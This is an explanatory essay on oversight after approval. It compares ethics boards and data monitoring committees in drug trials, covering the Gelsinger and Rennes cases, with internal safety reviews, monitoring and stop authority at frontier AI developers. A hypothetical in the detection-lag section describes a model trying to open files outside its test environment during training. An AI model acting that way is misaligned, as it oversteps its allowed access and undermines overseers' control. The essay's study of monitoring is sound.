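# Ongoing Oversight of High-Risk AI Development After Initial Approval

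## How a risky project is overseen after it has been approved

Continuing oversight is the repeated examination of a risky project after its first approval. Medical research has practised it for decades. Before a drug trial begins, a committee must agree that the risks to participants are acceptable, and that committee, often with a second one, continues to review the trial while it runs. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable current general-purpose models, have begun to set up their own reviews, most of them internal. In both fields, a project can pass its first review honestly and become dangerous months later. Whether the danger is noticed and dealt with in time depends a good deal on who sees the evidence and whether they have the power to stop the project.

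### Why one approval is not enough

Reviewers first approve a project based on a forecast from its plan and any earlier studies, but some harms are too rare or too slow to appear in those studies. Dworkin, Evans and colleagues (2020) point out in *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* that trials of drugs for chronic pain almost never last more than three months, while patients outside trials may take the same drugs for years. Trials can also be too small to reveal rare harms. Confirmatory trials in this field typically enrol 300 to 800 people. If 400 of them take a new drug that seriously harms one patient in 2,000, the chance that no one in the trial suffers that harm is (1 − 1/2,000)^400, or about 82 percent.

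With an AI model, the difficulty starts earlier because the model does not yet exist when the project is approved. The developer estimates its future abilities from the planned amount of data and computation. These estimates are useful but inexact, and Belfield (2025) argues in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that companies should watch for surprises during training. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had to revise an estimate of this kind in the summer of 2026. On 7 August it determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's risk policy. By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet that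 level.

Clinical trial investigators also change their plans after approval. They add a dose, admit sicker patients or rewrite the consent form, and each change can invalidate the reasoning behind the approval. AI projects change mainly through wider use. A model that could only answer questions in a test environment gains the ability to run code, then access to the company's own systems, then millions of users. Sometimes new evidence matters even though the project hasn't changed. For example, a trial of a related drug may report an unexpected harm that is relevant to every similar trial still running.

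### The two committees in medical research

The older of medicine's safeguards is the ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. A hospital or university usually runs its own, though several institutions may share one. The board must approve research on people before it starts, and mainly considers whether the study minimizes risks and whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. After approval, the board conducts continuing review at intervals suited to the risk, and at least once a year, according to 2010 guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A later revision of the rules exempted some low-risk studies from continuing review. Between reviews, investigators need the board's approval before they change the study, except to remove an immediate hazard to participants.

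For the yearly review, the board works largely from what the investigator sends. HHS recommends a progress report with the number of people enrolled, withdrawals and the reasons for them, complaints, a summary of adverse events (harms to participants during the study, whatever their cause), and any new findings about risk. HHS does not expect the board to search the scientific literature itself. It also advises the board to start by presuming that the research still meets the criteria, and to look for new information that would change that.

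Under a federal regulation, *§ 46.113 Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, an ethics board may suspend or end its approval of a study that breaks the board's requirements or has been associated with unexpected serious harm to participants. But the board has limited access to the data. Most drug trials compare a group on the new treatment with a control group, and hide who is in which group so that expectations don't distort the results. The board generally sees only these "blinded" data. It may learn that 20 of 1,000 elderly participants have had heart attacks, but not how many were in each group. An even split would give no reason to suspect the drug, while seventeen in the treatment group and three in the control group would suggest that it is dangerous.

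The monitoring board reviews that comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes how these boards work in draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The FDA's final guidance of 2006, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees*, remains in effect until a new version replaces it. The idea goes back to 1967, when outside advisers to the National Heart Institute recommended formal committees to review results as trials progressed. Someone had to monitor the interim data to protect participants, and the people who had designed and run a trial could not be expected to be fully objective about them.

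The sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, generally appoints the monitoring board, sometimes through a steering committee. Members are mostly clinicians and experts in trials, with at least one biostatistician. Apart from their fee, they should have no continuing financial tie to the sponsor. At each interim analysis, done before the trial is finished, they compare the groups' results in a closed session with only the statistician who prepared the figures also present. The sponsor may join an open session on matters such as recruitment and dropouts. A written charter sets the procedures in advance, and a statistical plan can include stopping boundaries, which define when interim results are strong enough to consider ending the trial.

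FDA rules require a monitoring board only for one kind of emergency research, in which patients cannot give consent. The agency strongly recommends a board for trials where participants risk death or serious illness. It also acknowledges that a board may be of little use in a short trial, since enrolment can end before the members have anything to review.

A clinical trial's monitoring board makes recommendations and the sponsor decides whether to follow them, although accounts of famous trials often describe the board as "stopping" a study. The board usually recommends continuing as planned, but it may also propose a lower dose, tighter entry criteria, a warning to participants, a temporary halt or an end to the trial. The FDA states explicitly that the sponsor makes the final decision on ending a trial. This is consistent with US rules, which define the sponsor as the party that takes responsibility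 for the investigation. It also means that the party deciding whether to follow the board's advice may have a large financial stake in the trial.

Stop authority is the power to halt a project, not just advise a halt. In medicine, the monitoring board sees the comparison between groups but can only advise, while the ethics board can withdraw its approval but normally has not seen the comparison. Sponsors and investigators must tell the ethics board about significant new information, including the monitoring board's recommendations. If a sponsor rejected advice to stop, the ethics board could therefore still withdraw its approval, provided it had been told about the advice.

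### The stages of a frontier AI project

A frontier model passes through planning, training, internal deployment, release and later updates. In most places, no outside committee has to approve any of these stages. The developer decides whether to proceed under a safety framework, which is its own published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some laws now impose duties during this process, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document relating its practices to requirements in California and the European Union. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development.

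At the planning stage, approval means deciding to commit computing power to a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce the model. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training, "as appropriate". Belfield proposes that they also tell the public or their home governments beforehand the dates of the run, the expected abilities of the model, how they will monitor it, and how many weeks outside testers will get. A later reviewer could then compare the finished model with what the company had disclosed.

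During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are versions of the unfinished model that it can test. A test at a checkpoint resembles an interim analysis, but it need not lead to a fresh approval, and the run can continue until someone halts it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI went further in September 2026, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If developers adopted that rule, someone would have to justify continuing each run. OpenAI presents full safety cases, like those used in aviation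 and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model in its research and operations, often before the public hears of it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats it as a distinct stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring, and Anthropic has a review process before internal deployment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. That determination may come some time after employees start using the model, so outsiders may learn of the risks only later.

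Approval looks most formal when a model is released to customers. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Drug trials separate advice from decision in the same way, although OpenAI's advisers are employees. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the risk anyway.

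Developers update AI models after release by issuing new versions, adding tools and changing safeguards. Whether an update needs a new review depends on how the developer classifies it. Anthropic publishes a general risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

The standard of review can also change. Anthropic put five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current one commits it to delay only in particular situations, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors, and otherwise lets it decide whether to pause. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stopped,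 the least careful would set the pace of development. A drug company cannot similarly rewrite the criteria that an ethics board applies to its trial, because they are in federal regulations.

### Five steps from warning to halt

In both a drug trial and an AI training run, a warning has to go through the same five steps before it protects anyone.

1. A sign appears. There is something that a person could observe, such as a cluster of adverse events, a test result or an odd entry in a log.
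2. The sign reaches the overseer. A report that stays at one hospital, or a log that nobody opens, fails here.
3. The overseer recognises it. The board or safety team has the evidence and sees that it points to a real danger.
4. Someone decides. This takes a person or body with stop authority, who may have received the finding only as advice.
5. The decision is obeyed. Clinics stop giving the drug, or engineers halt the run and withdraw the copies already in use.

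The third step is difficult because an overseer can also react to a false alarm. Early results fluctuate, and the FDA warns that repeatedly checking safety data raises the risk of finding a harm that is not there. Monitoring boards usually accept weaker evidence to stop a clinical trial for harm than for benefit, but they still require some evidence.

Detection lag is the time between the first observable sign of a problem and its recognition by someone able to act. In a hypothetical case, a log records a model trying to open files outside its test environment on day 10 of a training run. An engineer reads the log on day 24 and reports it. On day 27 the head of research, who can halt the run, reads the report and accepts that the problem is real, and the run stops on day 28. The detection lag is 17 days, including 14 before anyone read the log. The last day, spent deciding to halt the run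 and carrying out the order, is not part of the lag. A monitoring board can recognise a danger without being able to order a halt, so it helps to record both when the board saw the problem and when the sponsor accepted it.

Published targets for response time may cover only part of the delay between the start of a problem and the response to it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces worrying activity by a model. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The alert target is measured from when the system detects the activity, so it can still be met even if the system takes a week to detect it.

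The start of the lag can also be hard to date. In a drug trial with elderly patients, some would have heart attacks even without the drug, so the first heart attack doesn't show a problem, but an excess over the control group does. That excess builds up gradually and is much easier to see for someone who already knows how the trial ended.

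## Yearly review by research ethics boards

With yearly reviews, a problem that emerges partway through a trial can go unexamined for nearly twelve months, or six on average if it emerges at a random time. US rules therefore also require investigators to tell the ethics board about unexpected serious harms, and about changes they want to make, while the study is under way. Most of the evidence on how boards handle this paperwork comes from federal inspectors and auditors, who have looked closely at how boards work but have hardly examined whether participants end up safer.

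### What the board has to decide

At continuing review, a board applies the same criteria as when it first approved the study. It must weigh the risks again and, according to HHS, find that participants are giving informed consent and, where appropriate, that the study plan provides for monitoring the data for safety. If the study carries more than minimal risk, a majority of the members must generally meet to discuss it, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific. If a criterion is not met, the board must require changes, postpone its decision or refuse to renew the approval.

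HHS recommends that, besides the progress report, the investigator send the current protocol (the detailed plan of the study), the consent form, any proposed changes and the monitoring board's latest report, if there is one. Often one member of the ethics board reads the whole file and presents it to the others. HHS suggests that if many participants have withdrawn because of serious adverse events, the study may be riskier than the ethics board thought. If the progress report doesn't match the protocol, HHS says the ethics board should put off its decision, or renew approval for a short period such as a month, while it asks the investigator to explain.

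Nearly all of this material comes from the investigator, who may not report departures from the plan. So the rules require each board to have a procedure for deciding which studies need someone else to confirm that nothing important has changed. The board may also observe the research and the consent process, or have a third party do so.

### What inspectors found in 1998

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998) examined how boards carried out these duties in practice. Inspectors spoke with representatives of about 75 boards, visited boards at six academic health centres, sat in on meetings and accompanied FDA inspectors on site visits. They did not audit the boards or investigate particular cases. The report concluded that continuing review was "of limited scope and significance", and that boards often read annual reports, adverse-event reports and amendments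 hurriedly and superficially.

At the six centres, a board meeting lasted about two and a half hours and covered, on average, 18 initial reviews, 9 expedited reviews (a faster procedure for low-risk studies), 43 protocol amendments and 21 adverse-event reports. That is 91 items, or an average of roughly 1.6 minutes each. Members surely did not divide the time equally, since many amendments were trivial and an expedited review needs only one experienced member. But an uneven split leaves even less time for research already under way. If each initial review took just six minutes, the other 73 items would have had about 35 seconds each.

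The averages include no separate figure for annual reviews. At one meeting, the inspectors found the board quickly approving several of these reviews in the last 15 minutes, relying on earlier work by a primary reviewer and the staff. Many board members told the inspectors they considered the annual review unproductive unless a problem was already apparent, and some left it to the staff.

Adverse-event reports were meant to cover the months between annual reviews. Sponsors worried about liability and preferred to over-report, so boards that oversaw large trials received far more reports than they could use. One board received an average of 200 a month, and another received several boxes within a few weeks. An official at one board counted 53 adverse-event reports across its last two meetings, none of which had led to any change. The inspectors wrote that this was not at all unusual. When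 a board did act on a report, it usually revised the wording about risks in the consent form.

The reports were hard to use partly because they seldom gave the number of patients enrolled across the whole trial. Suppose a board receives five reports of liver failure from a trial running at 60 hospitals. If 200 patients have taken the drug, one in 40 has been harmed, and the board should probably intervene. If 10,000 have taken it, one in 2,000 has been harmed, which might be no higher than the rate among similar patients who never took the drug. A board that knows only about the five cases cannot tell these situations apart.

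Monitoring boards had the missing figures because they saw the accumulated results of the whole trial. However, they and the teams that audited trial sites reported their findings to sponsors and investigators, who only occasionally passed them on to the ethics boards. One large academic centre had been regularly asking sponsors for the monitoring boards' data, and no sponsor had refused so far. The inspectors had not heard of any other board that had tried this with similar success. The FDA did not routinely tell ethics boards when it took action against an investigator, and some board officials had learned of such cases from the press.

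Boards could have visited research sites, but they rarely did. Of the eleven independent boards (boards that belong to no research institution) that the inspectors interviewed, five had no routine policy for site visits. Visits might have uncovered problems. In an earlier inquiry into medical device trials, the same office found reason for concern at 11 of the 20 sites it visited. In one case, investigators had implanted a device in three times as many people as the protocol allowed. In another, researchers continued their work for six weeks after the board had suspended it.

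### Why the boards fell short

The inspectors identified workload as the main cause. The number of initial reviews at the centres they visited had grown by an average of 42 percent in five years, and some boards were responsible for more than 2,000 protocols. Board members were volunteers whose hospitals wanted them to spend their time on patients who brought in revenue. Sponsors and researchers press for quick decisions on new proposals because a study can't start until the board has dealt with it, but nobody presses in the same way for a careful second look at a study that is already running.

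The boards had problems that more time would not have solved. An ethics board has to judge research from every department of a hospital, while a monitoring board's members are experts in the trial's subject. Officials at several ethics boards worried that they lacked the knowledge to assess results. The boards also had few outsiders. Federal rules require at least one member who is not a scientist and one with no tie to the institution, and a single person can fill both roles. Most boards had more than five members, but outsiders rarely made up even a fifth of the membership.

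The inspectors gave particular weight to trust. Board members reviewed their colleagues' work and assumed good intentions. "We are not watchdogs," said one, who saw the board's job as protecting participants at the start. Many officials feared that researchers would stop cooperating if boards did any policing. The inspectors took this concern seriously and called trust a strength of the system, but they also thought it kept boards from discovering departures from approved plans. One board that used a computer to scan published research had found investigators who had never submitted their studies for review.

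The evidence may not represent smaller hospitals, because the six centres were among the most heavily funded in the country and their boards probably had fuller agendas. Board officials also had an interest in describing themselves as overworked. But the inspectors attended meetings themselves, and the device inquiry gives some independent support for their worry about what paper reviews miss. The inspectors wrote that they were not claiming widespread abuse. They found that protections were weak but did not establish how many people had been harmed as a result.

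### Who checks the boards

A quarter of a century later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how the government supervises the country's roughly 2,300 ethics boards. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), GAO reported that the FDA averaged 133 board inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS responsible for research that the department conducts or funds, averaged about seven a year, less than 1 percent of the boards it oversees, and had three or four people in its compliance division.

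An FDA inspector examines up to three research protocols along with the board's minutes and procedures, while an OHRP team looks at 30 to 50 studies and attends one or two meetings. The FDA classified 4 percent of its inspections as serious enough for regulatory action, and OHRP found violations in 42 percent of its own. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the FDA's other 96 percent include boards with lesser faults and OHRP more often inspects in response to a complaint. The most common failings among boards that received formal FDA warnings were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. An inspector can find these faults by reading the files, but it is much harder to tell from the files whether a board's members would recognise a dangerous trial.

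GAO also found errors in the data that both agencies use to choose whom to inspect. One organisation with eight boards reported their combined number of protocols for each board, so it appeared to review eight times as many as it did. Even when OHRP does investigate, it can take years to finish. In two cases it closed in 2022, it sent its final letter about five years after opening the investigation.

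GAO had tested the boards more directly in 2009. Its undercover investigators invented a medical device and sent three independent boards a protocol for testing it on people. One board approved the protocol. That board then agreed to take on no new FDA-regulated studies and to allow no new participants into existing ones, and later closed. GAO also registered a fictitious board with OHRP, which accepted the registration. HHS officials replied that the department did not check whether registrations were factual, lacked the staff to do so and did not think it worthwhile.

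A test of three boards cannot show how common such failures are, and it concerned first approval. But HHS tells boards to presume at continuing review that the earlier judgement was sound, so a poor first review can weaken all the later ones. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a broader study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 first reviews by 20 boards. It reports that the boards consistently discussed the consent form, and when they did, they asked for changes 88 percent of the time. They rarely discussed how anyone would monitor the data, and in half of the reviews they did not compare risks with benefits. Members may have considered some of these points in private. The lack of discussion about monitoring matters for later reviews because the monitoring plan largely determines what a board will be able to learn.

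### Fewer studies to review, and fewer boards

The Common Rule governs most government-funded research on people in the United States. HHS and 15 other federal departments and agencies published a major revision in 2017, and most of it took effect in January 2019. The revision ended the general requirement for continuing review of minimal-risk studies that qualify for expedited approval. A study is minimal-risk if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or a routine medical examination. *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) states that the revision was meant to strengthen protection while reducing the burden on researchers.

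These two aims can conflict, but the 1998 findings suggest why they might be compatible here. If a board spends its last 15 minutes renewing interview studies that hardly anyone expects to cause harm, it has less time for a cancer trial. Dropping the low-risk renewals reduces protection only slightly and frees some attention. The benefit depends on boards spending the saved time on riskier studies, and a busy hospital might instead use it to approve new research faster.

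The change does not affect the yearly review of trials that carry more than minimal risk. The FDA still requires annual review even of minimal-risk studies of the products it regulates. In September 2022 it proposed bringing its rules closer to the revised Common Rule, but the Congressional Research Service found in April 2026 that the agency had not finalised the proposal.

Another part of the revision may affect continuing review more. Since January 2020, federally funded research at several US institutions has generally had to use a single ethics board, whereas before each institution could use its own. One board can receive the adverse-event reports from every site, which should make it easier to obtain the denominators that the boards of the 1990s lacked, but it will be far from most of the sites. Researchers expected the policy to bring more work to independent boards. GAO reported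 that these boards' share of research on investigational drugs had already grown from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021. Some policymakers worry that for-profit boards have a reason to put the number of reviews ahead of their quality.

### What regulators have done since 2023

GAO made four recommendations. It asked OHRP to correct its data on boards' workloads, asked OHRP and the FDA each to assess every year whether they were inspecting enough boards, and asked HHS to have the two agencies look for ways to measure whether boards protect people. HHS agreed with all four. GAO's status updates, the latest from June 2024, list all four as still open and two of them as partly addressed.

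The FDA has made the most definite change. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years, with no fixed timetable for other boards. It calculated that inspecting every board that often would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times what it was managing. It also found that independent boards reviewed about half of all FDA-regulated clinical research but made up less than 5 percent of the boards selected for inspection in 2023 and 2024. Giving priority to independent boards seems a sensible use of limited staff, since one failing independent board could affect many trials. The FDA has also begun piloting remote assessments.

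HHS turned to its advisory committee on research protections, SACHRP, for advice on measuring effectiveness. JD Supra reported that David Forster, one of the members who led the discussion, described the task as both defining effectiveness and measuring it, and thought more than one measure might be necessary. In October 2023, SACHRP recommended shared definitions, new measuring tools and grants for research on the best methods. OHRP and the FDA formed a working group and consulted other agencies.

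Much of this effort then lost its institutional support. SACHRP's March 2025 meeting was cancelled, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted that no others were scheduled. The advocacy group Public Citizen reports that the Trump administration disbanded the committee that spring and that OHRP shrank to about 10 employees, compared with about 40 at full staffing. PureSource News quoted an HHS spokeswoman as saying that the office remained fully engaged and capable.

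An earlier case shows how much work a single faulty board can create. In 2021, OHRP received a report that a participant in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. Its investigators then found failures in how the institute's ethics board reviewed research in general, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. The office discovered these wider problems only because someone reported the death. Lisa Buchanan, who then led the compliance division, estimated that the case had taken up 60 to 70 percent of the division's time.

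HHS is meanwhile considering another revision of the Common Rule. In its regulatory plan, HHS says the revision is meant to uphold protections while reducing burden and ambiguity, and gives expanded exemptions as an example of a possible change.

### Whether unmeasured means ineffective

GAO found no validated measure of how well ethics boards protect participants. It cited four reviews of the research, the earliest a 2011 systematic review by Abbott and Grady. According to *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015), published studies examined matters such as the boards' composition, speed and consistency, and did not try to measure any effect on participants' welfare or rights. Because researchers have not tested for a benefit, the lack of evidence for one does not show that yearly review is ineffective.

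The benefits of review are hard to measure, partly because a prevented harm leaves no record. If a board insists on an extra blood test and the investigator lowers a patient's dose as a result, nobody can show that the board prevented kidney failure. The sponsor or the patient's own doctor might have caught the problem anyway. The burdens are much easier to count, and a research group at the University of Pennsylvania observes that scholars have studied them well but have studied the benefits very little. This imbalance can distort policy, because officials deciding whether to cut a review will have figures for the burdens but not the benefits.

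Adverse-event rates are hard to use as a measure of a board's work, because a board that oversees cancer trials will see more deaths than one that oversees sleep studies, however good its work. Officials revising the Common Rule considered a central federal database of adverse events but left it out after many commenters doubted that the figures would be valid.

*Some reflections* proposes randomized trials or studies that follow groups over time. For rare, serious harms, such a trial would have to be enormous. If one participant in 1,000 suffers an avoidable serious harm without yearly review, and the review halves that rate, the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives a trial of about 47,000 participants in each group, or 94,000 in total. That size would provide an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5 percent significance level. The trials behind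 the 50 new therapies that the FDA's drug centre approved in 2021 had a little over 38,000 participants combined. Researchers would also need to randomize whole studies or boards, which would raise the number further. They would need far fewer participants if they measured something more common, such as whether participants understood the risks or whether investigators kept to the approved protocol.

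Yearly review may also deter violations. An investigator who expects questions about enrolment next spring may keep to the limit all year, and the board will then receive an unremarkable report and change nothing. The 53 adverse-event reports that led to no change are therefore consistent both with boards that weren't really reading and with trials that were well run because investigators knew a board would read the reports. Because deterrence depends on some chance of being caught, it is much more plausible for things a board can check on paper, such as an outdated consent form, than for what happens in the clinic when no one visits.

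The 1998 evidence includes no figures on outcomes, but it does support a narrower criticism. A board that receives neither the number of patients nor the comparison between treatment groups cannot recognise a gradual excess of heart attacks, even if its members have more time or better intentions. Yearly review therefore offers little protection against this kind of danger unless someone else notices it first and tells the board.

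GAO lists several indirect ways to test whether boards notice the problems they could detect, including peer audits of meetings and mock protocols that contain ethical problems. An auditor could adapt the mock protocol to continuing review by sending boards an annual report with, for example, unflagged enrolment above the approved limit, and counting how many boards raised it. The revised Common Rule also makes a comparison possible, because some minimal-risk studies no longer have yearly reviews while similar ones under FDA rules still do. Serious harm is too rare in such studies for a useful comparison, but departures from the protocol might be common enough. Molly Klote, who became OHRP's director in early 2025, had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for a staff member to study provisions of the revised rule. Defino (2025) reported in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major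 Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* that the work was disrupted when she lost her job that July, after six months.

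## Two trials that went on dosing after a warning: Philadelphia 1999 and Rennes 2016

An ethics board that reviews a trial once a year depends on the research team to report trouble between reviews. In two small trials, one at the University of Pennsylvania in the late 1990s and one in Rennes, France, in January 2016, the team had a serious warning and went on to dose more people. One participant died in each trial. Both were phase 1 trials, which test safety by giving a low dose to a few people and higher doses to later groups, called cohorts. In a trial this small, the warning may be one patient's blood test or one ambulance call.

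### Philadelphia: a strict rule for halting

The Pennsylvania trial tested a gene therapy for ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Researchers put a working copy of the gene into a weakened cold virus and infused it into the liver. James Wilson, who directed the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, was the trial's sponsor and so could halt it. *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (Wilson, 2009) describes a plan to give the virus to six cohorts of three adults, roughly tripling the dose from one cohort to the next. An earlier version of the virus had caused fatal liver damage and clotting problems in monkeys, at 17 times the highest dose planned for people.

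The protocol set two safety thresholds. If two patients had Grade II toxicity, the study would go on hold until the research team, two ethics boards and the FDA had all accepted an explanation. A single case of Grade III toxicity or worse would also halt the study, and one bad laboratory result could be enough.

The first participant received the virus on 7 April 1997. According to the charges FDA (2002) brought against Wilson, the reports to the university's ethics board were inaccurate from the start. In his August 1997 progress report, Wilson wrote that no participants had had adverse effects, although all three people treated so far had had Grade I and II reactions. In February 1998 the FDA told the institute to wait at least 30 days between participants, to see whether any anaemia cleared up, but the institute treated the next person after 14 days.

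On 25 June 1998, one participant's liver enzymes, which leak into the blood when liver cells are damaged, had risen to between five and eight times the upper limit of normal. This was Grade III, and it is the first result requiring a halt under the protocol that the charges date exactly. Wilson instead wrote to the ethics board of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia that there had been no significant toxicities from the treatment. The FDA presumes he sent this letter on 29 June, four days after the result. On 14 August he told the university's board the same thing. The table he attached covered only the first 48 hours after each infusion and graded this participant's reaction as II.

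That report covered ten participants, and the team then treated eight more. The FDA's *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000) lists Grade III liver reactions in all four members of the fourth cohort, though the patients' medical histories may explain some of them. The FDA's 2002 charge of failing to halt the study is based on two participants.

Animal experiments also gave warnings. On 27 October 1998 the institute gave a monkey a high dose of the same type of virus for a separate cancer project, and within two days the monkey showed signs of a dangerous clotting disorder. Two monkeys given related viruses became so ill that staff put them down within five days. Wilson recalls that the OTC team discussed these results, concluded that they added nothing to what regulators already knew, and planned to include them in the next annual report to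 the FDA. The team treated another participant on 17 November without changing the consent form.

On 9 August 1999 Wilson told the university's board in another yearly report that "no serious adverse effects have occurred as a result of this study." On 13 September the team treated Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of the disease, as the second member of the highest-dose cohort. His ammonia had measured 114 and 91 micromoles per litre in the days before, above the limit of 70 for joining the trial. Wilson had also agreed with the FDA in 1996 that any man in a cohort would be treated third, because men with the disorder may be more fragile than women. Gelsinger developed severe inflammation and his organs failed. He died on 17 September, 98 hours after the infusion, and the institute stopped the trial.

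### What the FDA knew, and what the university disputed

The FDA knew much more than the ethics boards did. It acknowledged in 2000 that Wilson had discussed some of the Grade III reactions with the agency, which had let him enrol one more person after each report. The institute admitted in its reply to the inspectors, summarised in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Institute for Human Gene Therapy's Response to FDA*, that it had submitted data on two participants in January 1999 that were due the previous October and November. But it pointed out that the FDA had these reports for more than six months before approving the sixth cohort in August 1999.

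This is a good point in the institute's favour, and makes it harder to argue that prompt reporting alone would have saved Gelsinger. It doesn't excuse the reports to the ethics boards. The FDA argued that the false reports had kept the university's board from considering whether to stop raising the dose or to review the trial more than once a year. Had the board read of severe liver reactions in 1998, it might still have accepted the explanations that the FDA did, but it never had the chance to ask about them.

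The institute also denied that Gelsinger's ammonia level or his sex had caused his death, and noted that the FDA had never claimed the ammonia level did. Wilson maintains that nobody could have predicted Gelsinger's reaction. It was a different kind of reaction from the fevers and liver changes seen earlier, and a 19-year-old woman had just received the same dose with only passing symptoms. Wilson may well be right, but the halt rule required the team to stop when it saw severe toxicity, whether or not it could predict how the next patient would react. If the team had stopped in June 1998, it would have had to justify every later infusion.

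At a public meeting in December 1999, the researchers admitted that they should have notified the FDA sooner, but Wilson denied that human error by his team had caused the death, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn researchers admit lapses in gene study* (1999). The FDA put all the institute's trials on hold in January 2000. In 2005 the university agreed to pay $517,496 to settle the government's civil fraud allegations, and Children's National Medical Center, where one of the investigators worked, agreed to pay $514,622. The University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005) reports that the institutions and the three investigators did not admit the allegations and maintained that their conduct had been lawful. Wilson accepted five years of restrictions on his work with human participants. In 2009 he wrote that a number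 of the allegations "indeed had merit" and that the non-compliance was inexcusable.

The first of the five steps from warning to halt worked, because routine blood tests detected the liver damage within days. The second failed with both ethics boards, and some of the evidence reached the FDA months late. The third is at least doubtful, because the FDA did not treat the evidence as a reason to stop once it arrived. The fourth failed most plainly, because Wilson had the power to halt the trial and his protocol required him to, but he did not.

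The main failure was therefore that the institute did not follow a rule, though some rules were also unclear. The protocol did not specify when a participant's ammonia had to be under the limit, and the institute lacked a standard procedure for getting the FDA's explicit agreement before raising the dose. The consent form promised a discussion with the FDA before each new dose level, but before the fifth cohort the institute only sent a report.

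Wilson's account suggests how a team could lose track of its own rules. The researchers revised the protocol four times, making as many as 54 changes in one revision. Each research nurse covered up to three gene therapy trials, and a quality assurance group of at most seven people covered up to seven trials. Wilson had also founded a gene therapy company, Genovo, in which he and the university held stock. The university had barred him from working at Genovo and limited him to nonvoting stock amounting to less than 30 percent of the company. Wilson concluded that he could not rule out that this conflict of interest had influenced him.

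### Rennes: the approved plan

The Rennes trial tested BIA 10-2474, a pill that blocks an enzyme called FAAH and so raises the level of a cannabis-like substance the body makes. The Portuguese drug company Bial sponsored the trial and hired a French research company, Biotrial, to run it in healthy, paid volunteers. France's medicines agency, ANSM, authorised the trial on 26 June 2015, and the regional ethics committee approved it. The government later sent in its social affairs inspectorate, whose report, *Enquête sur des incidents graves* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), reconstructs the trial almost hour by hour.

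Between July and October 2015, eight cohorts took single doses that rose from 0.25 to 100 milligrams, and nobody had a serious adverse event. Twelve more volunteers took 40 milligrams twice, once fasting and once after a fatty breakfast, also without serious harm. On 6 October, before the last single-dose cohort had taken its pills, Biotrial began giving successive cohorts a daily dose for ten days, at 2.5, 5, 10 and then 20 milligrams. Six people in each cohort of eight took the drug and two took a placebo, an inactive pill. Some volunteers on 10 milligrams had headaches and disturbed vision, which passed and did not recur at 20 milligrams. The inspectors did not think these symptoms should have stopped the trial, but thought Biotrial should have watched the later volunteers more closely for neurological problems.

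Bial and Biotrial next chose 50 milligrams a day, two and a half times the previous dose. They had not yet measured how much drug had built up in the blood of the 20-milligram cohort, and the protocol allowed them to go ahead without those measurements. They relied instead on the 10-milligram cohort, in which repeated doses had raised exposure about 1.7 times. If the same factor applied at 50 milligrams, volunteers would face the equivalent of a single dose of about 85 milligrams, and others had already tolerated a single dose of 100. But this assumes that exposure rises in proportion to the dose. ANSM's expert committee thought the drug might accumulate to toxic levels above about 40 milligrams. Bial's experts disagreed, and the inspectors said they could not settle the question.

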